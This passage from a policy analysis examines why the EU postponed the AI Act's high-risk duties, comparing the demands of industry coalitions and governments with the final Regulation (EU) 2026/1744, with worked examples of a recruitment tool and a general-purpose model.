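Late standards are a good reason for a delay, but they do not fully explain why the Commission refused one in July and agreed to one in November. On 4 July, a journalist told Regnier that the standards were not expected until the summer of 2026. By November, however, Virkkunen's forecast that they would be ready within a month had proved wrong. She had told ministers in June that late standards might justify postponing parts of the Act, and the November proposal followed that logic. The planned package also gave the Commission a way to make the change. On this reading, Regnier's refusal applied only until the package was ready, and the Commission's position changed less than his words suggest.

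### Pressure from governments

Governments, unlike companies, had a vote on the proposal. In June, Poland had suggested postponing only the duties whose compliance tools were missing, which was also closer to the November mechanism than anything in the July letter. The Commission discussed the package with member states in Council working groups in June and September, and Denmark, which chaired the Council from July, kept pressing for a pause.

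On 23 October the EU's heads of government called on the Commission to "swiftly bring forward" further simplification packages, including one on digital rules. This gave the digital package political backing, but the Commission had announced it months earlier, and the leaders called for simplification in general, not for a delay to the AI Act.

France and Germany made their most visible intervention on 18 November, at the Berlin summit on digital sovereignty. *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation* (MacCarthy and Propp, 2025) quotes Macron warning that Europe must not become a "vassal" in the rivalry between the United States and China, and Merz calling for a European digital path. Those remarks were about dependence on foreign technology. The Commission presented its proposal the next day, so their remarks can hardly have shaped the text. Any French and German influence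 would have had to come earlier, in less public discussions.

### American companies and the Trump administration

In January 2026 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued that the decisive pressure had come from the United States. Their *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposed changes with requests from large technology companies and their associations. On the delay, it quotes three submissions to the autumn call for evidence. CCIA, an association whose members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta, wanted the Commission to wait at least 12 months after guidance, codes of practice or standards became available. DigitalEurope, to which all the large American technology companies belong, asked for at least 12 months from the publication of harmonised standards. Meta wanted the EU to pause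 the Act and reform it during the pause.

CCIA and DigitalEurope asked for a waiting period tied to compliance tools, and the Commission proposed one. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. They conclude that a year-long campaign by the companies and the Trump administration "has clearly paid off".

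Matching texts cannot establish that, because anyone worried about late standards might think of waiting for them. The Polish government had done so by June, before these submissions existed, and the Commission's text would match its idea just as well. A comparison that starts from the Commission's proposals also shows little of what it turned down. The Commission did not grant Meta's request to pause the whole Act. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems, while the Commission proposed dropping it only for systems that providers considered exempt. The proposed delay also differed from the one the associations had requested. Stand-alone systems would get six months after the trigger instead of twelve, and the final dates would apply whether or not the standards were ready.

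Showing influence would require internal drafts that changed after a meeting, or officials' notes citing a company's request as the reason for a change. Without such evidence, the comparison shows only that these companies had asked for something like the proposal and that it suited them.

MacCarthy and Propp think that European worries about competitiveness mattered more than pressure from the Trump administration. The administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code of Practice, and in August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies. But MacCarthy and Propp point out that the Commission left alone the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the laws on large platforms that Washington was most likely to target. Within weeks of the proposal, the Commission had also opened new investigations into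 Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google, and fined X €120 million.

This shows that the Commission was willing to annoy Washington, though it might have seen the high-risk delay as an easy concession. Its handling of general-purpose models is stronger evidence against American pressure as the explanation. The duties on those models fall heavily on American developers, yet the Commission neither postponed them in August nor tried to suspend them in November.

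### The coalition's share

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl never mention the coalition. That may reflect their focus on American technology companies, since much of the coalition's membership is European industry. The omission also fits the proposal, which differed from what the coalition's chief executives had requested. They had asked for a fixed two-year delay for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission proposed no delay for general-purpose models and a variable delay of up to 16 months for high-risk systems. Both wanted to postpone the high-risk duties, but governments and trade associations had raised that idea before the coalition did.

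One signatory of the July letter, Daniel Abbou, did claim success. Abbou is president of the European AI Forum, an umbrella group for 13 national AI associations. The day after the proposal, he said in the Forum's press release, *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025), that the Commission was responding to "a long-standing demand by numerous European start-ups". The release says that many of the Forum's own proposals had been included in the text, and does not mention the coalition or the July letter. DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) similarly says that the association had led industry calls for simplification since early 2025 and published detailed recommendations in June, before the coalition's letter. Associations have an interest in telling their members that lobbying works, and they cannot all be credited with the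 same influence.

The coalition helped make "stop the clock" the slogan of the debate. In September, Euronews was still quoting the coalition's request for a "two-year clock-stop" as the position of business, alongside Draghi's call. This publicity may have made a shorter delay look moderate, but there is no direct evidence that officials saw it that way.

There is also little evidence of direct contact between the coalition and the Commission. The EU AI Champions Initiative announced a dialogue with von der Leyen at the Paris summit in February, five months before it asked for a pause. The Commission's programme for Virkkunen at the same summit included a workshop on "AI Champions and AI Factories", but "AI champions" is a common term for leading companies and may not refer to the coalition. The Commission says it held many bilateral meetings with stakeholders about the digital package during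 2025, but it does not name them in its proposal. Even a full list might not show how much of the lobbying was the coalition's, because its members could have attended in their own name or through a trade association.

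## 2026: the delay becomes law, compared with what was asked

Parliament and the Council had to approve the Commission's November 2025 proposal by 2 August 2026, or the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would start on their original date. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It gave the coalition's chief executives two thirds of the delay they had requested for stand-alone systems and no delay for general-purpose models.

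### Eight months in Parliament and the Council

The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. Five days later, two of Parliament's committees adopted theirs by 101 votes to 9, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The full Parliament followed on 26 March, with 569 votes in favour, 45 against and 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

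Support in Parliament had weakened by June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* gives the final vote as 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. Few members had moved to outright opposition, but abstentions had grown more than sevenfold.

The AI Act delay took 222 days from proposal to adoption, compared with 47 for the delay to the sustainability rules. The main difference was that the Commission had put the AI Act's new dates in the same proposal as changes to the rules themselves. In February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE asked lawmakers to adopt the dates separately under an accelerated procedure, arguing that the August deadline was distorting the debate about everything else. Lawmakers kept the package together, so until the summer companies had to prepare for a deadline they expected to be postponed.

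### Fixed dates instead of a trigger

Parliament and the Council removed the trigger that would have tied the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, and kept only the Commission's final dates. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes this to a shared concern that companies would not know when the rules would take effect. Ireland had called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty in comments that the Council collected in February.

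Business groups disagreed about whether the duties should start on fixed dates or depend on standards being ready. *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) summarises the institutions' positions, and Niestadt's longer briefing for Parliament's research service covers those of the lobby groups. Two telecoms associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were in place. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, also wanted to keep the link to standards. The technology association CCIA had asked for such a link in the autumn but now favoured fixed dates, and named the two that became law. These were the Commission's own final dates, so the match is little evidence of CCIA's influence.

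The trigger would also have given companies a reason to delay the standards, as Caroli pointed out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* when the Commission published its proposal. With fixed dates, late standards only make it harder for companies to comply.

Fixed dates do not ensure that the standards will be ready. Recital 40 of the regulation calls on the Commission to have standards and guidance in place "in due time", but there is no consequence if it fails to do so. Fixing the dates also gave every company the longest delay the Commission had offered, and ruled out an earlier start even if the standards arrive early.

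### Request and result

| | Original start | Start requested in the July letter | Start in the final law | Delay granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | August 2028 (24 months) | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Product-embedded high-risk systems | 2 August 2027 | Date not mentioned | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | August 2027 (24 months) | 2 August 2025 | None |

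Makers of products such as medical devices got a one-year delay that the chief executives had not explicitly requested. If the signatories meant their request for a two-year delay to cover those products too, the delay was half as long as they had requested.

The table leaves out the exemption for systems already on the market, which may matter more to some companies than the delay. The original Act set the cut-off for this exemption at 2 August 2026, and the amendment moves it to the date when the high-risk duties start. That is 16 months later for stand-alone systems and apparently two years later for product-embedded systems, whose original cut-off was also August 2026 even though their duties were to begin a year after that.

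Recital 39 keeps the Commission's rule that selling a single unit before the cut-off exempts later ones. The 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities was already in the original Article 111(2), so it is not part of the delay.

### A recruitment tool and a general-purpose model

Suppose a company starts selling software that ranks job applicants, a stand-alone high-risk system, in March 2027.

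Under the original law, the high-risk duties would have been in force for seven months by then, and the company would have had to meet them before the first sale.

Under the coalition's request, the duties would have started in August 2028, and the company could have launched the tool without meeting them. The chief executives did not say whether the August 2026 cut-off for existing systems should also move. If lawmakers had left it in place, the tool would have had to comply from August 2028, but if they had moved it along with the starting date, the tool would have stayed exempt.

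The final law moves both dates. The tool reaches the market about nine months before 2 December 2027, so it is exempt. The company can keep selling it to new private customers as long as the design does not change significantly. An applicant the tool rejects in 2035 might still have none of the Act's high-risk protections. For this product, the final law's 16-month delay could help the company more than a two-year pause alone.

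A competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 must comply from the first day. The rule favours products already on sale and gives their makers a reason not to improve them. How long an exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. The original Act's recitals equate this with a "substantial modification", the term Hugo Weber of Mirakl said nobody could define. Software companies revise their products often, so many exemptions may be short.

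The amendment does not help the provider of a general-purpose model released in September 2025. The Act's duties for such models had started the month before, so the provider had to meet them at release. Since 2 August 2026, as originally planned, the Commission has been able to fine the provider for not meeting them. The pause that the chief executives wanted would have postponed the duties until August 2027, almost two years after the release, and the provider would probably have replaced the model by then.

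### Changes to the rules themselves

The chief executives had also complained about overlapping rules, and the largest change in this area was for machinery. The original Act listed twelve product laws whose products had to meet its high-risk requirements directly. On 12 March, business associations wrote to lawmakers asking them to regulate AI in such products through the product laws instead. Parliament's position would have done this for all twelve laws, but the final text does so only for machinery.

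Machinery makers will follow the EU's Machinery Regulation for AI safety, and most of the AI Act will not apply to them directly. But the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act and give consistent protection, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The change saves manufacturers from working under two laws at once, but it may not reduce what they have to do. It is closer to the substantive reform that Siemens's Roland Busch demanded.

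For the other eleven laws, which cover products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to identify duplicate requirements. It may limit an AI Act requirement where the product law already protects people at least as well. The regulation provides for this through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block, although the Council's press release, published as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, refers to implementing acts. Philips, which signed the July letter, will not know how much relief its medical equipment gets until the Commission decides.

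Lawmakers also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", which determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI used only for convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts. For example, software that shortens waiting times for a lift would normally fall outside the definition, but it would still be high-risk if a malfunction could endanger passengers. The change partly addresses the complaint of companies that told General Catalyst they could not tell which risk category their products belonged in.

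On some other points Parliament and the Council gave companies less than the Commission had proposed:

- **Registration.** Lawmakers kept it for Annex III systems that their providers consider not to be high-risk, but shortened the form.
- **AI literacy.** Companies must still support their staff's learning about AI, but need not guarantee any particular level.
- **Marking of AI-generated content.** Providers of systems already on the market got until 2 December 2026, two months less than the Commission had proposed. CCIA had wanted six months more than the proposal.

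According to Niestadt's briefing, the Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, was to come from dropping the literacy duty, and between €68 million and €204 million from the later start for high-risk systems. Since lawmakers kept a softer literacy duty, the actual savings are probably smaller than the Commission estimated.

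The law also contains a ban that the coalition had not asked for. Since 2 December 2026 companies may not sell AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if they can easily produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. This creates a new obligation for makers of general image generators, which may include Black Forest Labs, a signatory of the July letter. People who use a system to make such material also break the law, even if the system is legal.

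### Judgements on the law

The two members who steered the law through Parliament described it differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs, "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said it extended some timelines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture". McNamara's description is more accurate, because the existing bans and the duties for general-purpose AI continued to apply. DLA Piper (2026) told its clients that the law was neither a suspension of the Act nor wholesale deregulation.

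AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis with other European organisations, argues that the amendment should never have happened. The groups say the Commission should have supported the original Act with guidance, resources, enforcement and timely standards instead of reopening it before some of its most important safeguards applied. Parliament and the Council had met some of the critics' earlier objections, notably by keeping registration, but they retained the delay and the exemption for existing systems.

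Recital 2 presents the changes as a way to ease compliance "without reducing the level of protection". That may be true for machinery, if the Commission copies the requirements faithfully. The claim is hard to reconcile with the recruitment tool, which may now never have to meet the high-risk requirements.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only postponed the problem. The standards are still unfinished, and because they are meant to work across all sectors, one that suits hospitals may be useless to the police. Few testing organisations are qualified to assess a product under several laws at once. She warns that companies will be as uncertain in December 2027 as they were before, and that uncertainty favours those that can afford lawyers.

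The delay helps a company whose only problem is that the standard does not exist yet, provided the standard arrives before the new date, though Raposo is right that more time does not improve a badly designed standard. The amendment also partly addressed the shortage of testing organisations. Those already approved under product laws can assess AI in the same products for a transitional period, as long as they apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Raposo praises the ban on intimate images as proof that the EU can still legislate on substance. She does not discuss the transfer of machinery or the narrower definition of a safety component, although both make the kind of change to the Act's design that she says it needed.

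Companies had more reason to be pleased with the dates than with the rest of the law. In March, when the two institutions' positions were known, Inside Privacy expected the law to give businesses more time and a clearer deadline, but to change their duties less than the Commission had proposed. That prediction was largely right, except for machinery. It is unclear how the coalition judges the result.

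### Further demands

Business leaders kept lobbying while the law was under negotiation. In May 2026 a group of European technology chief executives published an opinion article calling for rules that would let European companies grow as large as their American rivals. European Business Magazine's *Europe’s Top Tech CEOs Warn Brussels* interpreted the timing as an attempt to influence the talks on the AI Act and other EU rules.

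In their letter of October 2026, the founders and scientists of The54 called the first Digital Omnibus "a welcome start" that must not be the end. In the chapter on simplification, they asked for a single set of company rules across the EU and common treatment of employee stock options, but not for another delay. Elsewhere they wanted governments to act as "anchor customers" for European technology, a phrase General Catalyst had also used in February 2025. The phrase is common in start-up policy, so it does not show that the coalition had a part in the letter.

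The signatories also want the Commission's current review of all EU digital laws to lead to binding simplification. The Commission closed a public consultation for that review in March 2026. If it proposes further changes to the AI Act, companies could again be preparing for the high-risk duties due in December 2027 while lawmakers rewrite them.
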